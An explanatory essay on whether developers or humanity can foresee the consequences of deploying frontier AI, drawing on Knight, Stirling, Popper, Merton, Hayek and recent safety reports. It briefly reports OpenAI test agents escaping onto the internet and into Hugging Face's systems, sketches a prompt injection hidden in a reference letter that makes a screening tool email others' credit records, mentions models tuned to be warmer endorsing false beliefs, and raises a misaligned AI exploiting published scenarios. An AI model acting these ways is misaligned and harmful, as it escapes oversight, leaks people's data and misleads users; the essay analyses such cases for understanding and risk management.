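# Can AI companies, or humanity as a whole, foresee the consequences of deploying frontier AI?

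## The claim and the terms it needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, together with the agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that developers build on them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make these models and deploy them, meaning they make them available to the public, business customers or their own staff. UN News (2026) reported that over one billion people use conversational AI every week. With that many users, the effects of a release depend on many things besides the model, and both developers and scientific advisers have said they cannot predict all of those effects.

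The claim can mean that no single company can foresee the consequences of deploying frontier AI, or that humanity as a whole cannot, even with all its knowledge combined. In both forms, foresight means identifying what might follow from an action early enough to do something about it, with or without probabilities. A forecast is harder, because it has to describe a future outcome precisely enough for someone to check. For example, a person who warned in 2020 that people would grow attached to talking software showed foresight. To make a forecast, they would have had to add something like a number and a date, such as one user in a thousand by 2025.

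If humanity cannot foresee a consequence, no company can either, because a company's knowledge is part of humanity's. But a company may fail to foresee something that a rival, a psychologist or its own users could have told it, in which case the consequence was unforeseen by the company but not unforeseeable. Sometimes only the company has the relevant knowledge. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) points out that developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, and that much of this never becomes public. So "humanity knew" can mean only that somebody somewhere knew, or it can mean that the knowledge had reached the people making the decision.

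### Who says it, and in what words

An early version of the claim appears in OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023). OpenAI had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, but wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that it "cannot predict all of the beneficial ways people will use our technology", or all the ways they will abuse it. It concluded that it had to learn from real-world use by gradually releasing systems to more people, a policy it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI was therefore using the admission to argue for releasing its systems, which is a reason to read it with some care. The admission was also narrow, because in the same passage OpenAI promised to work hard to prevent "foreseeable risks", so it thought some risks were foreseeable.

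OpenAI's later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, is broader. Near the end, OpenAI writes, "We don't even have all the questions." It expects the world after artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) to differ more from today's world than today's world differs from that of the 1500s. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that "No one can predict the future with complete confidence", but that people have to plan anyway.

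Dean Ball (2026) made a related but different claim in August 2026. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the first post on the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, Ball wrote that "no single company, single industry, or even single human society" could answer its questions alone. Ball was giving a personal view, and the questions concern power and how a free society keeps its balance when states may no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. The claim is about who has the standing and the means to settle these questions, so someone who could foresee every consequence of AI could still agree with it. Fortune (2026) published a similar claim a few weeks earlier, that no single company can credibly slow down on its own, which is also about acting alone. Ball does mention foresight once, when discussing an episode that Fortune described in July 2026. AI agents in an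 OpenAI test broke out onto the internet and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Ball takes this to show that agents can act in ways their operators did not anticipate.

The best evidence about humanity as a whole comes from bodies that try to speak for many countries. More than 100 experts, some of them nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to the report by Bengio and colleagues. The report warns of "unknown unknowns", possible outcomes that nobody has identified. When the United Nations (2026) announced the first report of its own scientific panel on AI that July, it described governments as making consequential decisions "under great uncertainty". Esther Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, highlighted the panel's finding that nobody can currently guarantee that AI will not cause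 catastrophic harm. That finding does not by itself show a lack of foresight, because people may be unable to rule out an outcome that they have described in great detail.

### Three strengths of the claim

"Cannot foresee the consequences" might mean that nobody can foresee every consequence, that nobody can foresee the most important ones, or that foresight about frontier AI is no better than guessing. People switch between these meanings, but refuting each one would take different evidence.

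Everyone quoted above is committed to the weak version, that some consequences will escape notice. A widely used AI system would count against it if someone had listed every one of the system's notable effects before release. Such a list would be surprising for any technology, so the weak version is almost certainly true. But it gives a company or a government very little guidance, because it is equally true of products that turn out harmless.

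The middle version, about the most important consequences, is the one worth arguing over. A document dated before deployment counts against it if the writer identified what later turned out to matter most, early enough for someone to act. A grave effect that no one had recorded in a company's files beforehand would support the claim for that company, and one that no one had recorded anywhere would support it for humanity. But long lists of possible harms are easy to write. Amodei remarks that it would not be hard to produce dozens of scenarios of AI spoiling ordinary human life by sitting down with the creator of the television series *Black Mirror*. If enough people write down enough scenarios, one of them will match whatever happens. A warning is better evidence of foresight when whoever wrote it singled it out from the rest and explained how the harm would come about. The verdict also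 depends on who decides which consequences were important, and whether they decided before or after seeing the outcome.

A run of forecasts that beat chance, or a simple rule such as "next year will look like this one", would refute the strong version. In full generality, that version already looks hard to defend. Amodei describes the "scaling laws" that Anthropic's founders helped to document, in which models get predictably better at nearly every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. But predicting a model's score on a skill is much easier than predicting the consequences of deploying it, and in the same essay Amodei calls the way models generalise from their training "mysterious and unpredictable". Refuting the strong version would also not refute the middle one, because a forecaster can beat chance on a hundred ordinary questions and still miss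 the one event that mattered.

### Four links from a model to its consequences

People disagree partly because they have different stages of the process in mind. A trained model's effect on society depends on what the model can do, how it behaves, how people use it, and what that use does to society. Foresight can fail at any of these four stages. A chatbot that people use for emotional support involves all four, and Bengio and colleagues gather evidence on each.

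Developers train a language model largely by having it predict the next word of a text. It learns to hold a consoling conversation along with everything else in human writing, even if nobody set out to build a counsellor. Having this ability doesn't establish how much good it does. Chatbots designed for mental health bring small-to-moderate improvements in managing depression, partly because they are available at any hour. The evidence for general-purpose models is more limited, and new abilities sometimes emerge that their developers didn't predict.

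**How it behaves.** A model can start to behave worse without losing the knowledge that standard benchmarks test. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer or more empathetic, as a company might reasonably want for a support chatbot. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, confirming false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same, so a developer who relied on those scores would have seen no warning sign.

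**How people use it.** Some people form a relationship with a chatbot without meaning to, after starting with ordinary work tasks. In a survey of 404 regular users of "AI companions" (chatbots designed for emotional engagement), enjoyment and curiosity were the most common reasons for continuing to use them, ahead of companionship. Bengio and colleagues report OpenAI figures showing that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment and about 0.07% show signs consistent with an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. The second figure is roughly 490,000 people, and on the same user base the first would be about a million.

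Rates this low are hard to detect before release. Suppose a company had run a one-week trial with 1,000 people drawn at random from a population with the 0.07% rate. The chance that the trial included nobody in such a crisis is (1 − 0.0007)^1000, or about 50%. With 10,000 people, the company could expect around seven cases, but it still could not tell whether the chatbot had contributed to them. Bengio and colleagues find no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental illness, and some evidence that already vulnerable people use chatbots more.

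**What that use does to society.** Some studies associate heavy use of AI companions with more loneliness and less contact with other people. Others find that chatbots relieve loneliness, and at least one finds no measurable effect on emotional dependence or social health. Hardly any studies have followed users for long. Researchers also lack methods for detecting whether small changes in many individuals add up to something larger, so effects on society are hard to identify even after they happen, let alone beforehand. By the time the effects are known, the habit may have set. This is the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is easy to change before anyone knows its effects and hard to change once they do. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sorts failures into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption, which correspond roughly to use, behaviour and society. The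 company calls the effects "unpredictable" only when describing societal disruption.

### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

"We can't foresee it" also covers several different states of knowledge. Most later writers start from a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Under risk, people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with fire insurance. Under uncertainty they do not, usually because the case is too unusual to belong to any such group. An insurer with ten thousand houses can be fairly sure how many will burn, but nobody has ten thousand first releases of a general-purpose chatbot to pool in the same way. Knight also briefly mentioned events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that it hardly makes sense to call them errors of judgment.

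Andrew Stirling, a scholar of science policy, gave that leftover category a proper place in *Keep it complex* (2010), and added another. Stirling asks two questions about any decision. How good is our knowledge of the possible outcomes? And how good is our knowledge of their likelihoods? The answers make a table of four conditions, to which the chatbot supplies examples:

| | Outcomes: knowledge is good | Outcomes: knowledge is poor or in dispute |
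|---|---|---|
| **Likelihoods: knowledge is good** | **Risk.** How often the chatbot makes an error on a fixed set of test questions | **Ambiguity.** Whether attachment to a chatbot is a comfort or a harm |
| **Likelihoods: knowledge is poor** | **Uncertainty.** Whether heavy users will be lonelier in ten years | **Ignorance.** Effects that nobody has thought of |

Ambiguity is the least familiar of these. It arises when people disagree about which outcomes matter or how to describe them, and more accurate counts do not resolve it. Psychologists can accept OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment and still dispute whether these are genuine relationships, or whether to compare them with a good friendship or with an evening alone. The box for ignorance cannot hold a real example, because an effect no longer belongs there once someone has written it down. Amodei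 calls his essay's last section on dangers "a catchall for unknown unknowns", but his illustrations include AI psychosis and addiction to AI. Since he can name these effects, they belong under uncertainty, and perhaps under ambiguity.

In ordinary speech, and in most law, "risk" covers all four conditions. Veve Fry's *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) objects to this broad use in the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by level of risk although it is unclear how to calculate the probabilities. Fry prefers to call some of the harms unknown unknowns. That seems to go too far, at least for Fry's own example, in which a developer set up an agent on GPT-4 with the aim of destroying humanity. Such misuse is easy to name but very hard to put a probability on, which makes it uncertainty. Fry's complaint about false precision is sounder. Stirling looked at 63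 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave narrow ranges or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. A number in a safety document therefore does not show that the danger is a risk in Knight's sense.

Some philosophers doubt that the line between risk and uncertainty matters in practice. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, Dominic Roser argues that policymakers nearly always have at least a subjective probability, and that they should use even a poor one when it is the best available. Knight partly agreed, since he thought that someone facing a single decision will turn an opinion into odds and treat them like any other odds. This argument is persuasive when the possible outcomes are known, but it is much less useful under ignorance, when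 some of them are not. A company can assign a 10% probability to "something we have not thought of", and that may be a sensible reason to keep money or staff in reserve, but it doesn't help the company decide what to test for.

### Three explanations of a surprise

"Nobody could have known" is one of three possible explanations for an unwelcome consequence. The consequence may have been unforeseeable, meaning that nobody could have expected it with the knowledge and methods of the time. It may have been foreseeable, but nobody looked for it. Or somebody may have foreseen it, but those who could have acted did not.

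The first step in classifying a case is to check the records from before deployment. If someone described the consequence there, the remaining questions are who knew and what they did about it. If no one did, the next question is whether someone could have found it with an existing method, such as an experiment, a survey or a brief literature search. The consequence was unforeseeable only if no such method would have revealed it.

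The answer can differ between a company and society as a whole. Stirling recalls that dissenters gave the first "early warnings" that certain industrial chemicals were damaging the ozone layer and that a brain disease was spreading through animal feed, and that no official assessment had listed either harm as a possible risk. A manufacturer that never read the dissenters had failed to look, while society had foreseen the harm, since the dissenters were part of it, but had not acted.

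Of the three verdicts, "unforeseeable" is the hardest to establish, because it requires proving that no one could have foreseen the consequence, often without access to the company's files. It is also the verdict that most favors whoever released the product. But companies do face a real difficulty. Any particular consequence might have been easy to find with the right test, but there are far more possible tests than anyone could run. How much searching a company should have done is therefore a matter of judgment. Philosophers discuss this as the question of when ignorance is culpable, and courts apply their own standard of what was reasonably foreseeable.

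Researchers found the warmer chatbots' errors by experiment, so a company that made its chatbot warmer without running such a test failed to look for errors it could have found. The head of a leading developer has already published dependence and delusion as concerns, so a company that meets them in its next product can hardly claim to be surprised, and the remaining question is how it responds. The UN Secretary-General made the same point on a larger scale when the scientific panel reported in July 2026, saying, "We can no longer say we did not know" (Global Issues, *‘The science is here’*, 2026). Loneliness across a whole society cannot be classified yet, because researchers have not established whether chatbots raise or lower it.

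## Theoretical arguments that some consequences are unforeseeable by anyone

Showing that a particular consequence was unforeseeable requires ruling out every method that could have revealed it, which is rarely possible. Several theorists instead argue from the nature of knowledge, or of society, that there must be some consequences that no one can foresee, however hard they look. If one of these arguments works, a company could show, without disclosing its internal records, that it was bound to miss something.

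### Popper on knowledge that does not exist yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument of this kind in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking "historicism", his name for theories such as Marx's that claim to find laws of history and to predict the future from them. Leaving out two final steps, which apply the result to historicism, the argument runs:

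1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth and limited resources would cause mass starvation. Malthus could not know what people would later learn about producing food, managing land and controlling population, and the starvation did not come.

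Popper found the second premise convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates this with the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957, not future knowledge. Popper conceded that this was not a logical proof, but he separately worked out a proof that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, a machine that tries to work out today what it will conclude next year has to go through the same reasoning, so it just reaches the conclusion a year early. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he inferred that no society can predict its own future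 knowledge either.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, then nobody has any of it now, but the definition doesn't show that there will be any. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know the answers they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. This objection seems right, but Popper's conclusion still has strong support from experience. The article itself accepts that discoveries have often surprised everyone and probably will again.

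Another reply, which the article mentions and sets aside, is that people can often predict the outline of a discovery without the details. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build one. This reply matters more in practice, because an outline may be enough to make a decision. A company that expects its next model to find flaws in software can warn the people who maintain the software without knowing which flaws it will find. But people can't predict even the outline of a harm if describing it requires a concept that nobody has yet. A factory inspector in 1850 could list poisons and explosions but not radioactive contamination, because nobody had discovered radioactivity.

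Popper excluded prediction only so far as the growth of knowledge may influence events. He allowed that economists, for example, can predict what will happen under stated conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that astronomers can make unconditional predictions of eclipses because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and that modern society is none of these. Popper also distinguished laws, which hold universally, from trends, which last only as long as the conditions behind them. The "scaling laws" that Amodei describes have something of both. A prediction that a model's error will fall by about a certain amount if a developer adds a certain amount of computing power is conditional, which is the kind Popper allowed. A prediction that models will reach a certain level by 2030 also depends on a continuing supply of money, chips and methods, and a discovery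 could change any of them.

Popper's readers disagree about how much prediction his argument allows. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani disputes the claim by science communicator Brett Hall that all predictions involving people are prophecies. Masrani compares two forecasts by Javier Milei, the economist who became president of Argentina. In one, Milei wrote that if the government lifted its currency controls, inflation could reach about 150% or 450%, depending on how far the demand for money fell. In the other, he predicted a "singularity" that would end economic scarcity, but gave no date. Masrani counts only the singularity as prophecy. A date and a condition make a forecast checkable, but new knowledge can still make it wrong, and a precise forecast for 2076 would be as vulnerable to this as Malthus's was. Forecasts are less vulnerable when they cover a short period or a subject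 that discoveries hardly affect. Sandberg (2021), in *Popper vs macrohistory*, also finds that Popper's critique goes too far in places.

Popper's argument also applies to AI systems that make discoveries themselves, since his proof covers calculating machines and a society's knowledge includes whatever its machines find out. Faster discovery shortens the period over which a forecaster can ignore new knowledge. If AI did ten years of research in one, a one-year forecast would be about as likely to be upset by new discoveries as a ten-year forecast used to be. A developer can also run a model privately before releasing it. The developer would then know what the model had discovered before the public did, and may be able to foresee consequences that the public cannot.

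### Merton on why people fail to anticipate

Popper's argument does not cover people who could have known the consequences of their actions but did not. The sociologist Robert Merton had discussed such cases two decades earlier in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). He started from the premises that people act to bring something about and that what follows depends on circumstances they only partly know or consider. He then gave five reasons why people fail to anticipate consequences.

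Merton used "ignorance" more broadly than Stirling did, to cover two situations. Sometimes the same action has different results in cases that look alike, because of differences that nobody can detect. At other times the knowledge is available, but getting it takes time and effort that people reasonably spend elsewhere. Error often comes from assuming, out of habit, that what worked before will work again. Merton called his third cause the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that someone wants the intended result so badly that they do not consider what else the action will do. Basic values can have the same effect. Merton's example, taken from Max Weber, was the Protestants whose faith demanded hard work and thrift whatever the consequences, and who grew rich enough to undermine their own austerity. The last cause is that a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes, whereas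 predicting a comet's return does not affect the comet.

On this list, only differences that nobody can detect, and sometimes people's reactions to a prediction, limit what anyone can know. Knowledge that would have taken more time or money to get was still obtainable. Habitual error is a failure of attention, while immediate interest and basic values keep people from wanting to look. For example, a company that makes its chatbot warmer might miss a consequence it could have known about. It may assume that its old safety tests still suffice, which is habit, or skip new tests because a rival launches next week, which is immediate interest. Or its staff may be so sure that comforting lonely people is good that they never ask about dependence, which is basic values.

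Real cases are hard to judge this way because one cause can produce another. A company eager to launch may never commission a study, and can then say truthfully that it did not know. To an outsider this looks like simple ignorance, though the company's interest in launching produced it. Hindsight causes the opposite mistake. A clue that was one of thousands beforehand looks obvious afterwards, so a real limit of knowledge looks like carelessness. People also revise their accounts of what they intended, like the rider Merton recalled who fell off a horse and announced that he was simply dismounting. Merton's paper gives good reason to expect unanticipated consequences, but it does not estimate how often each cause operates, so it gives little help in working out what share of those consequences nobody could have anticipated.

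### Forecasts that change what happens

Merton's last cause has become a separate argument, usually called reflexivity. If some people read a published forecast about themselves and act differently because of it, the outcome is no longer the one forecast, since it depends on how they act. Popper called this the Oedipus effect, because the prophecy that Oedipus would kill his father led his father to abandon him, which helped bring about the killing.

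Merton and McDonough both use Marx to illustrate how a forecast can defeat itself in this way. Merton thought socialist teaching had encouraged workers to organise and bargain, which slowed the impoverishment Marx had predicted. McDonough stresses that capitalists could also read Marx, learn where their system was weak and change their practices. Nobody can measure how much either effect mattered, because we can't observe the nineteenth century without Marx.

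A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) describes a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it will fail and withdraw their money. The claim in Fortune that no single AI company can credibly slow down might also be self-fulfilling, since a company that expects its rivals to keep going has a reason to keep going itself.

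But a forecaster can allow for the reaction. In an invented example, 9% of a bank's customers would fall for scam calls with cloned voices this year if nobody published a forecast. A published forecast makes customers warier, and each percentage point in it lowers the actual rate by half a point, so a forecast of x% leads to an actual rate of (9 − x/2)%. A forecast of 9% would be wrong, because the actual rate would be 4.5%, but a forecast of 6% would be correct. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can come true even though people react to it. If a quantity has fixed limits, as a percentage does, and the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, then at least one possible forecast would come true if published.

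Yes-or-no announcements can break that condition. If the authorities announce that a port will be attacked on Tuesday, they send guards and the attackers stay away. If the authorities announce that it won't be attacked, the guards stay home and the attackers come. The authorities could still make a correct forecast and keep it to themselves, so Masrani seems right that the effect makes prediction harder but not impossible. In practice, the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react (the half a point in the bank example), and nobody has measured that for a new kind of product. Reflexivity also makes forecasts harder to score, because a warning that people heeded can look like a false alarm.

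### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Forecasters can give probabilities only to outcomes that somebody has described, so any total an analyst computes leaves out possible outcomes that nobody has listed. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) models this problem for frontier AI. It contrasts AI with medicine, where people testing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but know what liver damage is and where to look for it. Medicine needed more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems that make this possible. Without a list of possible outcomes, people tend to treat the worst thing that has happened as the worst that can happen, which the paper, following Nassim Taleb, calls the Lucretius problem.

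Forecasters can add an "anything else" category to a list of possible outcomes and estimate its probability from past data. In 1953, I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the chance of the next observation being of a new kind is roughly the share of past observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. In a hypothetical record of 200 AI incidents, if 30 were each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next would be of a new kind would be about 15%. This estimate assumes that next year's incidents will follow the same probability distribution as last year's, which is doubtful after the release of a new model. It also doesn't measure how bad the new incident would be.

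Carpenter and colleagues put severity at the centre of their model. They sort catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not yet observed, and those that "God alone knows". They assume that nobody forgets an event once someone has imagined or observed it, so the unimagined group can only lose events to the other two. Losses up to time t are a sum over random events:

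X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes arrive at an average rate of λ a year, regardless of how long ago the last one was. If the average loss per catastrophe is ξ, the expected yearly loss is λ × ξ. The full model adds small, continuous changes, which scenario writing does not affect. The overall loss is the sum of the losses from all three groups of events.

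An analyst who relies on history estimates λ by dividing the number of observed catastrophes by the years of observation, and ξ by averaging their losses. If a type of catastrophe has never happened, the estimate of λ is zero. This is weak evidence that the true rate is zero, because a once-in-a-century catastrophe has about a 90% chance of not occurring in a given decade.

Carpenter and colleagues propose supplementing estimates from observed events with estimates from invented scenarios. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is and what it would cost. An agency combines both kinds of estimate, publishes the result and repeats the process. They take the idea from a US terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 a.m.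 on a particular Tuesday, although no such attack had ever happened.

Their estimator adds λ × ξ for observed events to λ × ξ for imagined ones. An analyst who writes no scenarios may still notice a fraction π of the imagined losses. That analyst's estimate falls short of theirs by (1 − π) × λ × ξ, with λ and ξ taken from the imagined events. The shortfall ranges from zero, if the analyst notices all of the imagined losses, to the full λ × ξ, if the analyst notices none.

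The following figures are invented to show how this works:

| Events | Average number per year | Loss per event | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.2 | $1bn | $0.2bn |
| Imagined but not observed | 0.01 | $50bn | $0.5bn |
| Unimagined | 0.005 | $200bn | $1.0bn |
| **All events** | | | **$1.7bn** |

An analyst who uses only history estimates losses of $0.2bn a year, about 12% of the true figure. Adding scenarios raises the estimate to $0.7bn, or 41%, if the underwriters judge them correctly. An analyst who wrote no scenarios but noticed 40% of the imagined losses would estimate $0.4bn. The formula gives the shortfall as (0.4 − 1) × 0.01 × $50bn, or −$0.3bn, but this is relative to the estimate with scenarios, which is itself $1bn too low. Nobody in the example could discover that $1bn error, because nobody could write the row for unimagined events. Carpenter and colleagues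 leave those events out of the comparison because, they say, no human or machine can detect them.

Past losses are an even worse guide to how much losses vary from year to year. If every event costs exactly the amount in the table, the variance of annual losses is the sum of each rate times the square of the loss. The standard deviation is then about $0.45bn for observed events alone and $5bn with the scenarios included, while the true value is about $15bn. A government that based its reserves on the historical figure would have far too little for a $50bn event.

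Besides improving the number, a scenario can show people how they might prevent a catastrophe. Carpenter and colleagues look for scenarios in which a different action at some point would have prevented it. In one of theirs, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a poison and releases it on the subway. They suggest that a company or government could watch for such requests to the model and for attempts to use suitable laboratories.

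Scenarios can also push an estimate too high. Nobody can check the underwriters' rates against a catastrophe that has not happened, and the basic model assumes that their errors average out to zero. If a vivid story led them to a rate of 0.05 instead of 0.01, the total estimate in the example would be $1bn too high, at $2.7bn, instead of $1bn too low, at $0.7bn. At any rate above 0.06, the estimate would be further from the truth than the one from history alone. This is a problem for Carpenter and colleagues' claim that even biased scenario writing is better than none as long as it produces new scenarios. They recognise the danger and keep the underwriters separate from the writers so that a frightening but far-fetched story can get a very low rate, but this helps only if such stories sway the underwriters less than the writers.

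Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Real catastrophes cluster and trigger one another, as when damage to power grids spreads to financial markets. Writers may keep producing variations on familiar stories. A misaligned AI system might also read the scenarios and favour harmful actions that humans had not yet imagined. This would be a form of reflexivity, and Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret for that reason. Under their stopping rule, writers continue while the expected benefit of another round exceeds its cost, but that benefit depends on a scenario the writers have not yet imagined. Their model assumes that expectations about such scenarios are stable, an assumption they say "may be violated easily".

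### Whether the missed consequences are the important ones

The listing problem and Popper's argument, once experience supplies its missing premise, make it very likely that some consequences of deploying frontier AI will surprise everyone. They do not show that these will be the important ones, because the theory gives no reason to expect large unimagined losses rather than small ones. In the example, unimagined events account for 59% of the expected loss only because each costs $200bn. If each cost $2bn, they would add $0.01bn a year, and an analyst with good scenarios would account for nearly 99% of the total.

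People may be more likely to foresee large harms than small ones, because large harms attract more thought and most of them end in something familiar, such as mass death, financial ruin or the loss of political freedom, even when the route is new. But people take precautions against the dangers they have identified, so a disproportionate share of the harms that still occur will be ones nobody identified. The balance between these effects may well differ between a single company, which has identified relatively few dangers, and a whole society, whose members have together identified many more but don't all know about all of them.

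## Theoretical arguments about what one company can see and what pooling knowledge adds

A developer of frontier AI knows things about its models that nobody else does, but it sees only part of what follows from deploying them. Other people know much of the rest. Unlike the future discoveries that Popper's argument concerned, this knowledge already exists, so someone could in principle collect it.

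### Knowledge that stays with users

The economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the classic account of scattered knowledge, argues against central planning. A planner can get scientific knowledge by appointing experts, but Hayek argued that an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo steamers would otherwise sail half empty. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly, and the planner's figures omit it because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality.

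A developer is in much the same position with its users. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot to convert a dose from one unit to another. The chatbot answers correctly, but the ward has just received pumps that use a third unit, and a tired colleague enters the number without converting it. The nurse might well have predicted this mistake, but the developer has only a record of a correct answer to an arithmetic question.

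Unlike Hayek's planner, developers have a vast number of conversations to search. If hundreds of nurses ask about the same pump, a pattern may show up. But a log contains only what people typed before they closed the window, so it has nothing from the nurses' patients. Developers can therefore learn a lot from logs about how people use a model, but much less about what happens afterwards to those people or to anyone else.

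Hayek gives a good reason to expect a developer to miss things, but a weaker one to expect society to combine scattered knowledge without deliberate effort. He thought that prices pool this knowledge. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why. But the patient's injury doesn't make the chatbot more expensive. Complaints, incident reports, lawsuits and insurance premiums carry some of the information, but slowly and with large gaps.

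### Harms that arise in other companies' products

Developers often assess a model early, before other companies have built anything on it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that many of the most consequential harms emerge only later, when those companies put the model into applications and deploy them at scale.

Suppose a software firm connects a model to a credit database and an email account, and sells the result to letting agents for screening tenants. One applicant hides an instruction in a reference letter that makes the tool email them everyone else's credit records. The developer had tested the model without this database, the software firm had tested its product only on honest letters, and the database's owner had assumed a human clerk would read the records. Ziosi and colleagues warn of "blind spots at integration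 points", and note that the industry has no standard way to list the components a product depends on or to say who is responsible for each connection.

The developer can't solve this by testing every product in advance. If customers can choose from just 20 tools, there are 190 pairs, 1,140 sets of three and over a million combinations in all. Each customer needs to test only the combination it sells, so dividing the work makes sense. But the customer also needs to know what this kind of model tends to get wrong, and the developer is usually the one who knows that. In the letting example, neither firm could easily have foreseen the leak alone, but they might have foreseen it together if they had talked for an afternoon.

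Developers could also see more than they do. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and give less systematic attention to who can access it and what they can connect it to. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Testers may also give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than its later users will. A harm missed for one of these reasons may have been foreseeable, but nobody looked for it.

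### Rivals, governments and other AI systems

Some of what a developer would need to know depends on decisions others have yet to make. Suppose a company is about to release a model that is good at finding security flaws in software. If governments already make suppliers fix flaws quickly, defenders may gain the most. If a rival releases an equally capable model a week later without safeguards, the company's safeguards will matter much less. The company can't simply find out what the rival has decided, because the rival may be waiting to see what the company does.

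The effects of several companies' decisions can also add up without appearing in any one company's assessment. Ziosi and colleagues describe the common practice of measuring "marginal risk", the risk a model adds compared with a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. Suppose five companies take turns releasing models, each 10% riskier than the last. Each company can truthfully report a small increase, but the fifth model is about 61% riskier than the model on the market at the start (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). Anyone who compared all five with that original model would see the full increase.

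Other AI systems cause a similar difficulty. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most assessments test a model in isolation, although agents from different companies increasingly interact in use. A developer can test how its agent negotiates with copies of itself, but it needs a rival's permission to test it against the rival's unreleased agent. Companies sometimes cooperate on testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and Anthropic's explanation, quoted by VentureBeat, was that there are too many possible test scenarios for any one research team to explore.

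### What only the developer knows

On many questions, though, the developer is much better placed than everyone else. It alone has its unreleased models, the results of its internal tests and the full record of how people use its products. Of the four links from a model to its effects on society, it probably sees the first three (what the model can do, how it behaves and how people use it) better than any outsider. An outside tester who gets a model shortly before release may learn of a problem months after the developer's staff did.

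Apollo Research tests AI models for signs of scheming against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who tested only the final version of a model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, because the incident arose much earlier in development. The paper adds that many dangers depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. An outsider with the finished model can't tell whether the company monitors every internal use of the model, or what staff do when the monitoring raises an alarm.

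Companies don't always share what they know in their public statements, either. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of an Anthropic report from August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be above it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement was compatible with all this, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a speed-up of 1.3.

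Having more information than outsiders doesn't guarantee that a company will judge better, though. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument, based partly on a survey of its own staff, that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR objected to the survey's small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger from AI that greatly speeds up AI research before it can fully automate it. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, mainly because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

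### How far outside assessors narrow the gap

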